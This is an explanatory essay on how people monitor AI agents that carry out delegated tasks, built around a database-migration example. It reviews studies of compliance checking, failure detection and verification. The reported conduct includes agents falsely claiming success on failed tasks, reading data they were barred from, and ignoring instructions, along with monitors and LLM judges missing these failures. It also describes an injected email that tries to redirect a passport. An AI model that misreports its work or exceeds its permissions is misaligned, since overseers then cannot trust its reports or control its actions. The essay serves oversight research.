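# The purposes of monitoring in delegation to AI agents: compliance, failure detection, intervention, performance data and reputation

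## What monitoring means when work is delegated to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out and using the result to plan the next one. People and firms give such agents whole tasks to complete on their own, and an agent can pass part of its task to another agent. Whoever delegates the work needs to know how it is going and how it went, and monitoring provides that information.

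Suppose an online retailer is changing databases. Its agent, A, hires another company's agent, B, to move 10,000 product records to the new database within 60 minutes for $200. B may not read the tables that hold customer data, and it may not delete the source records before the counts in the two databases match. B moves the records itself and passes the image files to a third agent, C.

The example looks a little ahead of current practice, since arrangements like it are still uncommon. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives and found that by mid-2026 firms had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent already starts worker agents for parts of a job.

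### What A would want to watch

A count at minute 60 shows whether all 10,000 records have arrived, but it can be correct even if B misbehaved or made mistakes. B could have read the customer tables along the way, or deleted the source at minute 40 and lost nothing only by luck. The prices could be in the wrong column. And if the job stalled at minute 10, a check at minute 60 comes fifty minutes too late to help.

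Users' complaints about real agents give a fuller list of failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for accounts of agents mishandling delegated tasks. They found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 kinds. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%) and reporting actions that the agent never took (10.3%). Acting outside the scope of the task made up 7.5%, and handing work to sub-agents in ways the user had not approved made up only 0.6%.

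These shares show how often people post about each kind of failure, not how often it happens. Among 73 experienced users asked about the 23 kinds, the ranking by how many had met each failure had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). A should use the list to decide what to look for, but should not treat the percentages as odds.

The same users judged the more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and sub-delegating without permission as both severe and hard to notice. The ratings call for some caution because nearly half of the 365 came from people who had never experienced the failure in question, and those people tended to rate failures as worse. Still, the pattern fits the database job, where anyone who checks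 the row count can see a stalled transfer, but reading the customer table leaves no trace in the result.

### Delegation and moral hazard

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a task into pieces. Delegation also hands over authority to act and responsibility for the result. The delegator is the person, firm or agent that hands over the task, and the delegatee is the agent or person that takes it on. If A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C, then B is both A's delegatee and C's delegator.

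*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents, divides the agreement between delegator and agent into four parts: the task, the authority that goes with it, the work and evidence the agent returns, and the setting in which someone accepts or rejects them. For B, these are the 10,000 records in 60 minutes, permission to use the product tables but not the customer tables, the filled database with its logs, and A's check before payment. In most current practice the contract is implicit, spread across a prompt, some access permissions and people's reviewing habits. This makes monitoring harder, because A can't check whether B stayed within limits that were never written down.

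Even a well-written agreement does not remove moral hazard, the incentive to take less care when others cannot fully observe one's actions. In the standard model, which *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) helped to establish, a hired agent privately chooses an action *a*. The outcome *x* depends on *a* and on chance, and the employer sees only *x*. If 9,700 records arrive, A cannot tell from that number whether B was careless or the network went down.

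With full observation A could simply penalise the wrong action. Holmström thought that full observation was generally impossible or far too expensive, so he asked when an imperfect extra signal *y* improves the contract. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he calls the answer the informativeness principle. A signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the outcome already reveals. It is worthless when the joint probability of outcome and signal factors like this:

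f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(y | x)

The second factor does not contain *a*, so once the employer knows the outcome, the signal adds no information about what the agent did. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, if precautions affect only the chance of a break-in, the size of the loss gives the insurer no further evidence about whether the customer took them.

A good signal can provide stronger evidence of care than the outcome alone. In an invented example, a careful B completes the move 95 times in 100 and a careless B 80 times. The careful B is only about 1.2 times as likely to complete the move (0.95 ÷ 0.80), so completion is weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful B also leaves a log of a row-by-row comparison in 90% of jobs and a careless B in 30%, whether or not the move succeeds. The careful B is then about 3.6 times as likely to produce both a completed move and a log. A progress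 message that B sends every ten seconds, whether or not it is careful, would not change the ratio.

The principle is limited to payment after the work is over, and the basic model has no stage at which the employer could step in. A would need a list of the 300 missing records to repair the database. But if chance alone decided which records went missing, the list would add nothing to A's knowledge of B's care, so it would be no use for setting B's pay.

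The moral hazard model assumes an agent that dislikes effort and risk, so it may not apply to software. Tomašev and colleagues grant that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They add that a badly specified objective can produce similar behaviour, and that agents working for different owners will bring those owners' unknown objectives with them. In the database job, the problem can arise whatever B's own goals are, because the company that runs B pays for the computing time each extra check uses and, if A looks only at the count, collects the same $200 without the check.

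### Monitoring and its five functions

Tomašev and colleagues define monitoring as systematically observing, measuring and verifying a delegated task's state, progress and outcomes. They assign it five functions: ensuring compliance with the contract, detecting failures, allowing intervention during the task, collecting data for later performance evaluation, and providing a basis for reputation systems. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment with it, so it does not show how well any actual system performs these functions.

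At minute 25 of the job, the new database has stopped growing at 4,000 records, and an access log shows that B has just queried a customer table. For compliance, A needs to establish whether that query broke the agreed terms, and needs a record that will hold up if B disputes it. For failure detection, A needs to know whether the transfer is stuck or just between batches. For intervention, someone or something must be able to pause or replace B, with 35 minutes left. As performance data, the stall is a single observation, of little use until A can compare it with other jobs of similar size. For reputation, the record has to reach other delegators in a form they can believe, whereas A's trust in B is a private belief.

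Monitoring in this sense has three neighbours, and writers do not always keep them apart.

The first is testing before deployment. For example, A could have B move 500 dummy records in a sealed copy of the database before hiring it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this is not enough. Controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, the same system can behave differently on the same input, and some models have detected that they were being tested. A good trial run is evidence about B in general, but it cannot show what B did in the retailer's live database during the actual job.

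Final verification is closer to monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as the separate step that closes the task, releases payment and establishes liability. But their definition of monitoring also covers outcomes, so counting the records could be either monitoring or verification. The useful difference is what happens as a result: if A counts the records at minute 30, it learns how the work is going, but if it counts them at the end and accepts the result, B is paid its $200.

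An audit comes later still, and an outsider often conducts it. Three months later, the retailer's auditor may want to know whether any contractor touched customer data during the move. The answer depends on what records monitoring kept at the time. The boundary between monitoring and auditing is not settled in practice. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list it as an open question.

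### Five choices in the design

Tomašev and colleagues divide the design of a monitoring system into five choices, each between a lightweight and an intensive option. They also want the parties to agree on the monitoring terms before work begins, including how often the delegatee reports, who may inspect what, and which data stay private.

The first choice is whether to monitor the outcome or the process. Outcome monitoring checks only the result, such as the number of records at minute 60. Process monitoring follows the agent's steps, its methods and what it uses, so only this kind could reveal the query to the customer table. It requires more resources, but the paper considers it essential when a task is long, critical or sensitive to how the work is done.

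Observation can also be direct or indirect. A observes B directly by asking for a status report or subscribing to a stream of events in which B announces each checkpoint, and indirectly by watching the row count rise in the new database. The paper classes direct observation as intensive and notes that indirect observation may be less precise. But status reports, unlike the row count, are B's own account of its work. False accounts of work done are among the most common complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, so A should not assume that more intensive monitoring is more trustworthy.

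Monitoring also varies in how much of B's workings A can see. Black-box monitoring covers B's inputs, outputs and visible effects, which are often all A can observe when another company owns B. White-box monitoring gives A access to B's reasoning, decision logic and memory. At minute 12, it might show that B plans to delete the source table early, and A would still have time to object. However, a plan with no apparent problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state.

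The fourth choice concerns privacy. B could hand over every intermediate file. If those files would reveal a conversion method that B's owner sells to other shops, B could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets one party show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs add delay and require more computation. They also cover only the property that the parties chose to prove, so a valid proof about the conversion would give A no information about the customer tables.

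Finally, A can monitor B alone, or it can monitor the whole chain by also requiring B to provide a signed statement, called an attestation, about C's work on the images.

These choices can be combined freely. Watching the row count climb, for example, is process-level, indirect and black-box monitoring. Not every task warrants intensive monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues point out that negotiation, contracts and checking add overhead, which can exceed the value of delegating short, routine, low-stakes jobs. An hour of a specialist's attention could use up much of the price of a $200 job.

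### What is measured and what it is for

The five functions are not the only way to divide the subject. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with practitioners, and from these they derived six categories of monitoring for AI systems in use:

| NIST category | What someone measures | In the database job |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Records arrive complete and in the right fields |
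| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | B's servers stay up for the hour |
| Human factors | Interaction with people, including quality and transparency | The retailer's staff can understand B's report |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Nobody hijacks B's database access |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, regulations, standards and guidelines | B's handling of data meets privacy law |
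| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Hardly applicable to a single job |

The job-specific entries are illustrations, and NIST says that its categories overlap. The categories cover a deployed system over its working life, whereas Tomašev and colleagues start from a single task. NIST also uses "compliance" to mean following the rules that apply to everyone, rather than the terms that A and B agreed to.

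The NIST categories differ from the five functions mainly in sorting monitoring by what someone measures rather than by how they use the measurement. For example, A can use a single operational measurement, such as a drop in transfer speed, to charge B for lateness, detect a possible fault, call in a replacement, update an estimate of B's speed or warn other customers. The NIST scheme has no category for intervention or reputation, and Rao and colleagues list "Why monitor?" among the field's unsettled questions.

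That gap matters if the five uses need different things from monitoring, and there are reasons to think they do. Someone who wants to rescue the transfer at minute 25 needs an early warning and can accept a few false alarms, while someone about to withhold $200 needs to be right. A record that other delegators can rely on has to be shared beyond A, though the retailer may want the details kept private. B's owner, knowing that an admitted error could lose it future work, has less reason to let B admit one while A could still fix it. The question is whether one monitoring design can serve all five uses, or whether a design that suits one will fail another.

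## Checking whether the agreed terms were met

Of the five uses, compliance depends most on what A and B wrote down before the work began. "Move the catalogue carefully and leave customer data alone" is a sensible instruction, but it would not settle a dispute. It leaves open what counts as careful, and whether a query that only counts customers touches their data. A checkable term needs a condition that is either true or false, a time limit, a party that it binds, the evidence that will decide the matter, and a consequence. The retailer's job has three obvious terms:

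| | Complete transfer | Customer data | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | All 10,000 records in the new database match a snapshot of the source | B reads no customer table | B deletes no source record before the two counts match |
| Time | By minute 60 | From B's first login to its last | From B's first login to its last |
| Party bound | B, including for the images it passes to C | B | B |
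| Evidence | Queries that A runs on the new database and the snapshot | The retailer's database access log | The access log and A's timestamped counts |
| Consequence | A pays the $200 only if B meets the term | B forfeits the $200, even if the transfer succeeds | B pays for restoring the records |

The transfer term requires the records themselves to match, not just their count. A needs the snapshot to check this because B may have deleted the source by minute 60.

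Agreements between computer services took much the same form long before AI agents. In WS-Agreement, a 2007 standard for web services, every guarantee has an objective and may also have a qualifying condition, which must hold before anyone evaluates the objective. WSAG4J's *Guarantee Definition*, part of the documentation for software that implements the standard, describes both as true-or-false expressions about measurable properties of the service. Here, a qualifying condition could require A to supply a working password, so that B would not be held responsible for the missing records if A never did.

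Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to protect the delegatee, such as by compensating it if the delegator cancels. Before work starts, they would pair each performance requirement with a way to verify it and an automatic penalty. If a result is too subjective or too costly to verify, they would have the delegator keep splitting the task until every piece fits an available check. For example, "The images should look right" might become "every image file opens, keeps its dimensions and belongs to the correct product", though a picture can pass all of those checks and still look wrong.

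### When a breach becomes certain

B can break the customer-data term at any moment, and later good behaviour does not undo the breach. A can confirm that B kept the term only after B has logged out for the last time. The transfer term has a deadline, so B can meet it early. If all the records match at minute 48, B has met the term. If they do not, A usually has to wait until minute 60 to call it a breach, even if the transfer looked hopeless at minute 25.

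A promise with no deadline, such as "B will eventually send a report", is nearly impossible to enforce, because B can always reply that the report is on its way. A monitor can check it only if something ends the wait, such as the close of the session.

When a term limits an average, a single bad result need not be a breach. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language for writing service-level agreements for AI agents, with guarantee terms built much like those of WS-Agreement. One example requires the average delay before an agent starts its reply to stay below one second over the last ten messages. An agent with nine delays of half a second and one of five seconds would pass, because its average is 0.95 seconds. The language can also express drift, by subtracting the previous period's average from the current one. It attaches an uncertainty to each measurement because the same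 agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

Terms like these would suit a retailer that hired B every night better than one with a single hour-long job. AgentSLA is also only a notation so far. Jouneaux and Cabot's software validates the text of an agreement but does not monitor an agent. They list creativity and diversity of output among the qualities a customer might care about, but they know of no precise way to measure them.

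Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, express the timing of terms in logic. Their formulas describe the sequence of an agent's tool calls, with G for "always", F for "eventually", U for "until", ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". Two of B's terms would look like this:

G ¬read_customer

(¬delete U match) ∨ G ¬delete

The second half of the deletion formula covers a run in which B never deletes anything. Each contract pairs such a guarantee with an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that the database accepts B's password. A small program reads the calls one by one and gives the contract one of three values:

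- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee and no continuation can repair it.
- IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the guarantee no longer binds the agent.
- ACTIVE covers everything else.

A contract marked ACTIVE may still require the agent to act, so ACTIVE does not mean the terms have been met. Suppose B must eventually confirm every deletion, written G(delete → F confirm). While a confirmation is missing, the contract stays ACTIVE, and it changes to FAIL only if the confirmation is still missing when the session ends. The formal model does not include elapsed time, so it handles deadlines in minutes less well, although the software can read a clock.

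The same checks can run on a recorded job, and in one study they found breaches that would be missed by checking only the result. One benchmark has customer-service agents handle conversations under a written policy, but scores them only on the final state of the database. On that measure, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that none of the four attempts breach the policy, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains.

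That drop is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all of it came from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of the successful runs broke that rule. Without it, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which terms it covers and how much people care about each.

A clean result from the checker is also weaker evidence than a flag. Xiao and colleagues ran it on recorded runs by 23 models on another benchmark. For 19 of the models it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs, but it caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe ones. Correcting the checker's most influential reading of the records raised that share by 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the missed runs to rules that the contracts did not cover. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose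 open-source software was the starting point for the tool, so independent tests would be welcome.

### Fulfilled, Violated and NotDetermined

WS-Agreement gives each guarantee one of three states. According to WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement State Model*, a guarantee is Fulfilled if the service currently meets it, Violated if the service currently does not, and NotDetermined if nothing relevant to it has happened. A guarantee also becomes NotDetermined when its qualifying condition does not hold, according to WSAG4J's *Guarantee Evaluation Example*.

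States that can change from day to day suit a service that runs for months, but the paying party needs a decision it can use to pay or refuse payment. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) keeps the three names but ties them to a deadline. Fulfilled means at least one observation up to the deadline satisfied the condition. Violated means the available observations did not show by the deadline that the condition was met. NotDetermined means the checking program could not read enough to decide, and a failed reading never counts as success.

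Under these definitions, NotDetermined can cover two situations that A should keep apart. In one, the term never applied, as when A forgot to supply the password, and B owes nothing. In the other, the term applied but the evidence is missing, perhaps because the access log was down for ten minutes. The parties should agree beforehand whom missing evidence will count against, because B's owner would gain from gaps in the log if they always counted in B's favour.

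### An experiment with a 30-second deadline

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their version on a live data service in which independently run storage sites appear to the user as one system. Changes at one site take time to reach the others, so an accepted command does not show that a file has arrived. The agents had to either copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived, or delete a file from every site and confirm that it was gone.

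An operator set the condition to be met in advance. A separate program with read-only access then checked the sites until a 30-second deadline, every three seconds for the copying task. The agent never saw the program's readings. Seven models (two GLM, two Claude, and one each from Qwen, Gemma and Llama) did eight runs each per experimental condition, for a total of 56 per condition. In another condition, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the copying task, so that no copy could arrive in time even though every command succeeded.

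They compared five ways of deciding whether to accept the work. A false pass is an accepted task that missed its deadline. A false alarm is a task that met the deadline but that the method rejected or could not decide. The table gives the number of runs out of 56:

| Accept the work if... | Copying: false passes | Copying: false alarms | Copying with delay: false passes | Deletion: false passes |
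|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent reports success | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| no call fails and no health alarm fires | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| a language model approves the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| one reading, taken when the agent reports, shows success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| readings up to the deadline show success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has zeros because those readings define the right answer. By that standard, the agents met the deadline in 33 of the 56 ordinary copying runs and 40 of the 56 deletions.

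The agents' own reports were poor evidence, even though the agents had usually checked before reporting. In 20 of the 21 false reports on ordinary copies, the agent had read something back first. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five times it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been accepted, and four times it read the folder's total size instead of the file's size. These are cases of false success, in which an agent claims a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

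The other methods failed in less obvious ways. Monitoring calls and health alarms did worst when the service was slow, because a slow service raises no alarm. A single reading at the time of the report worked almost perfectly for copies but passed 9 of the 16 failed deletions. The language model that judged transcripts did very well on false passes alone, but it rejected 20 of the 33 good copies and all 40 good deletions. It had no access to the storage sites, so it often had no grounds for a decision.

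The choice of deadline also mattered a good deal. Under the original deadline, 33 of the ordinary copying runs succeeded. A 40-second deadline would have raised that to 36, while a ten-second deadline, which is shorter than the service normally needs, would have put every agent in breach. In 19 of the runs, the file never arrived because the agent had sent no transfer command or had sent it to the wrong place.

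In a second set of runs, the system released the agent's report of completion only after a Fulfilled verdict. Otherwise it waited, called the agent again or eventually gave up. The system verified all 56 ordinary copies as complete, 29 of them only after a failed first attempt. With the added delay, every first attempt missed the deadline. Later attempts succeeded in 53 runs, and the system closed the other three as unverified. All 50 deletions that the researchers could set up properly also succeeded. Later observations contradicted none of the accepted results, though with 109 accepted copies the true error rate could still be as high as 3.4%.

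None of those recoveries changed the original verdict. When a file arrived late, the first attempt stayed Violated and the record gained a second entry for the later success. The same rule should hold for the database. Suppose B has moved 9,700 records at minute 60 and moves the last 300 by minute 66. The retailer has its catalogue and may be content, but B still missed the deadline. If A overwrites the verdict, the contract's 60-minute limit becomes 66 minutes in practice. If A wants to be lenient, it should soften the consequence and leave the verdict as it is. For example, the contract could set a payment of $150 for a job that B finishes up to ten minutes late.

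The gate added between 5% and 17% to spending on the two Claude models, the only ones with direct billing. For example, eight ordinary copies with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.84 instead of $1.57. These percentages are rough because each figure comes from only eight runs, and they exclude the cost of the storage service and its infrastructure. The checking program used little processor time, about 0.2 seconds per contract per minute.

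Telling the agent the terms also helped. In a separate comparison, agents that received the exact target, condition and deadline missed 8 of 56 copies, compared with 23 for agents with the ordinary prompt. They still claimed success in six of those eight. B's own report is therefore not enough to establish that the terms were met, even when B has been told what they are.

The experiment covered only one service and two simple tasks. A copy passed if the file at its destination was the right size, so a corrupted file of that size would also have passed. The researchers considered agents that make mistakes, but not agents that try to fool the check.

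### What A can see and what it can prove

Contract theory distinguishes what the parties can observe from what they can verify, which means prove to a court or an arbitrator. Suppose the transfer slows down between minutes 10 and 30 because B is busy with another client's job. B's owner knows this, and A's engineers can tell from the pattern of traffic. But when A refuses to pay, B's owner blames the network, and an arbitrator has only the two sides' conflicting accounts. A term requiring B to give the job its full attention would be unenforceable, even though both parties would know that B had broken it.

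Each term should name the evidence that will show whether it was met. For example, A and B can agree to use the access log to determine whether B read a customer table, so that neither has to argue about intentions. It also matters who supplies the evidence, because if the log is on the retailer's own server, someone could still claim that the retailer edited it.

A verdict of Violated does not prove whose fault the breach was. Orzechowski and colleagues had their program judge whether the agent or the service had caused each missed deadline. In the runs with the artificial delay, the program had the evidence it needed in 37 of 55 cases and was right in all 37. In the other 18, the agent had never sent a valid command, so nothing showed what the service would have done with one. For 39 breaches without an artificial delay, the researchers judged the cause without seeing the program's answer,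 and their judgment matched the program's in only 28. If A plans to withhold money for carelessness but not for network trouble, it should expect a fair number of disputes about causes.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) suggest automatic remedies for failures that records can establish, such as a refund when payment instructions do not match a bank's statements. If the available observations cannot show whether a failure occurred, the parties need more evidence or must accept the risk.

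When a term is a matter of judgement, the parties can partly get around this problem by naming an expert in advance and agreeing to accept its verdict. The expert may be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes AI judges that return a pass or a fail, which an automated contract then acts on. "The images look right" would become "the agreed model rates the images at least 7 out of 10", which A can prove to anyone.

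But a provable verdict can still be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that someone could write a hotel's description to win a good rating from the expert without making the hotel any better. In the experiment with storage sites, a capable model rejected every successful deletion when it had only the transcript to go on. The contract should therefore specify both who the judge is and what the judge gets to see.

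A can still act on knowledge it cannot prove to an arbitrator by hiring someone else next time, but it cannot rely on that knowledge to withhold the $200.

### How often A has to check

Checking costs money, so A may prefer to check only some jobs and penalise the breaches it finds. Suppose B could finish sooner by looking up supplier names in a customer table, which would save its owner *g* dollars. A examines a share *q* of jobs, an examination uncovers a real breach with probability *d*, and the penalty is *P*. The expected cost of a breach to B's owner is then q × d × P, and the breach does not pay as long as

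q × d × P ≥ g, or q ≥ g ÷ (d × P).

With a gain of $40, a detection rate of 0.8 and a penalty of $200, A must check at least $40 ÷ (0.8 × $200), or 25%, of its jobs. It has to choose them unpredictably, because otherwise B could cut corners on the jobs that A won't check.

The value of *d* should be the chance that A can prove the breach, since A cannot collect a penalty on suspicion alone. If A notices 80% of breaches but can prove only half of those to an arbitrator, *d* is 0.4 and the necessary checking rate doubles to 50%. A can therefore improve its evidence instead of checking more often.

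The size of the penalty matters as much as the checking rate. If the penalty were below $50, even checking every job would not deter the breach. Yet B's owner may have little to lose beyond the fee, especially if it can close one account and open another. Tomašev and colleagues propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents deposit a bond before high-consequence tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer verifies malicious or negligent conduct. A $200 bond on top of the $200 fee would lower the necessary checking rate to 12.5%.

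But a large penalty also makes the checker's mistakes more expensive. Suppose A wrongly finds a breach in 10% of the honest jobs it checks. B then faces an expected penalty even when honest, and only the extra expected penalty for cheating deters it. The condition becomes q × (0.8 − 0.1) × $200 ≥ $40, so A must check about 29% of jobs, and an honest B loses nearly $6 per job on average. B's owner will probably add that to the price or look for another customer.

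The calculation also assumes that an agent chooses whether to breach the terms. In the storage experiment, some models gave a site's ordinary name where the service required an internal identifier, and the threat of a penalty would not have helped them find the right one. A penalty can still give the company behind the agent a reason to fix such errors, but the fix helps with later jobs, after the retailer has already suffered the breach.

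### Making a breach impossible

Ciliberto and colleagues object to relying on penalties at all. Compensation cannot undo every harm, and the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach. Even if it did, they argue, a legal duty alone would not give the agent a reason to care. They would rather prevent breaches, whatever the agent intends.

Under this scheme, the agent works inside a controlled environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract allows. The parties write their constraints in a formal language. With every tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call will respect those constraints, and the Airlock runs the call only if a checking program accepts the proof. Finding the proof may be hard, but the agent does that work, and checking a finished proof is comparatively easy.

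If *C* stands for the constraints, a call with input *i* from state *s* has to satisfy

for every state s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

where *D* is a model of the tool that lists every state the call might lead to, including those along the way. The agent usually sees only part of the current state, so the proof has to cover every *s* that fits what it can see. The rule also requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Otherwise a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically.

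In their worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a €2,000 budget, a minimum hotel rating of 7 out of 10 and a rule that the passport may go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock rejects the call because no valid proof exists. An email then instructs the agent to send the passport to a different address, and that call also fails, without the Airlock needing to detect the greed in the first case or the trick in the second. The scheme protects the agency as well, because the agent can collect the €300 fee without asking the family once it can prove that it has confirmed the bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa.

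B's limits on customer data and early deletion would fit this scheme well. A query to a customer table would have no valid proof, so it would never run, and A would have no breach to penalise. The gate cannot enforce the transfer term in the same way, because it can block B's actions but cannot make B move 10,000 records by minute 60. If B fails, the Airlock can only close the contract and return the retailer's money. Even with prohibitions, A can enforce a term before an action runs only if the gate has the information to check it at that moment.

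The main reply to the objection is that prevention works only for terms that the parties can state formally, as Ciliberto and colleagues largely concede. If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could prove that it met the terms and still book a useless trip. A contract can use an expert's rating as a measure of quality, but the proof then shows only that the expert gave the rating. The guarantee also depends on accurate models of the tools. If an apparently harmless product query can return customer names through a shared table, but the model omits this, the Airlock will accept a valid proof and let the names through.

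No one has yet shown that the scheme is practical. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems by computer, but they leave for later work whether agents can find the proofs in time, what resources that would take, and whether the contracts would capture what people meant. They also develop the scheme for one agent under one contract, so it does not yet cover the images that B passes to C.

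## Detecting that a task is failing

The checks described so far compare B's work with terms A and B wrote down, but a job can also go wrong in ways neither foresaw. A task fails when the delegator does not get what they needed from it, whether or not the contract covers the problem. Failure and breach often occur together, as when only 9,700 records arrive, but either can occur alone.

Suppose that by minute 48 all 10,000 records match the snapshot, and B has left the customer tables alone and deleted nothing early. The old database stored prices in dollars, but the new shop software reads that field as cents, so a $20 shirt would sell for 20 cents. B has met every term and earned its $200, but the retailer can't open its shop with those prices.

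In the opposite case, B breaks the customer-data term by looking up some supplier names in a customer table, but delivers a perfect catalogue on time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who call such cases corrupt successes. They found broken procedures in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes.

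A can't name the evidence in advance for a failure it hasn't thought of, as it can for a contract term.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

The simplest version of the problem, detecting whether a computer has crashed, is much older than AI agents. The monitored computer sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to another computer at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the second computer suspects a crash.

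A monitor that stops receiving heartbeats, the regular messages showing that an agent is still running, can't be certain the agent has crashed, because a slow network produces the same silence. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accuracy means that it doesn't suspect processes that are still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by suspecting every process or none, but the resulting detector is useless. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no detector can guarantee both properties, so practical detectors make mistakes and withdraw a suspicion when a late heartbeat arrives.

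A guarantee that a detector will eventually notice a failure is not enough for a job that lasts an hour. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2002) therefore measures how fast a detector notices real failures and how well it avoids false alarms. Its accuracy measures include the time between mistakes and how long each mistake lasts.

To see how these conflict, suppose B sends A a heartbeat every ten seconds. The network loses 1% of them at random and delivers the rest immediately. A restarts its timer whenever one arrives.

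| Timeout | Time to notice a crash | Heartbeats lost in a row that cause a false alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 to 15 seconds | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 25 seconds | 15 to 25 seconds | 2 | 28 hours |
| 35 seconds | 25 to 35 seconds | 3 | About 4 months |

With the shortest timeout, A would wrongly suspect B three or four times during the job, usually for five seconds until the next heartbeat arrived. Lengthening the timeout by ten seconds would remove almost all of these false alarms. Results are worse on real networks, which often lose several messages together, a situation that *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003) examines. A shorter timeout still brings faster detection and more false alarms.

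### An agent that is running and wrong

Chandra and Toueg studied processes that crash, but an AI agent can also fail while its software runs normally. At minute 25, B might be copying the same 4,000 records over and over while sending every heartbeat on time. In the collection by Mittal and colleagues, Reddit users complained most about this kind of failure.

A could watch the row count instead, which would reveal the loop. But if B were putting every price in the wrong column, the row count would still climb normally. B might then finish early and report success, and its heartbeats, progress and report would give A no reason to look closer.

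Agents sometimes report success on tasks they have failed. Advani examined 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents from eight model families handle airline, retail and telecom customers. A program compared each run's final state with the correct one and found that 1,730 runs had failed. Advani then used text patterns to sort the failures by the agent's closing message. The agent claimed to have done the task in 616 of them (36%) and admitted a problem or transferred the customer in 753, while the other 361 were unclear. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time.

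These figures are shares of failures, so they are higher than the risk A faces on any one job. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of those claims, or one in fourteen, were false.

The rate of false success depended heavily on the model and the setting. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote out long reasoning before it answered, but tended to use it to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False success accounted for nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the lower rate, though Advani warns that a single domain with 15 false successes can't establish the cause.

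On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. When they stop, they record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so there is no need to interpret a closing message. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (76%) were marked "success". The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and Advani included only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure, so 76% is a poor estimate of the rate for a current agent.

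### Why a second reader can miss false success

A can ask another language model to read the record of B's work and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested this on tau2-bench with five judge models and five prompts, and gave some judges the full task specification. Advani measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination, in which the judge did not see the closing message, scored 0.64.

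Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. They were more likely to accept a failed run when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. On AppWorld, where the runs had no closing message, the judges treated a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up.

None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a newer model might do better. But like the judge in the storage experiment, it would still have only a record of the work to judge from.

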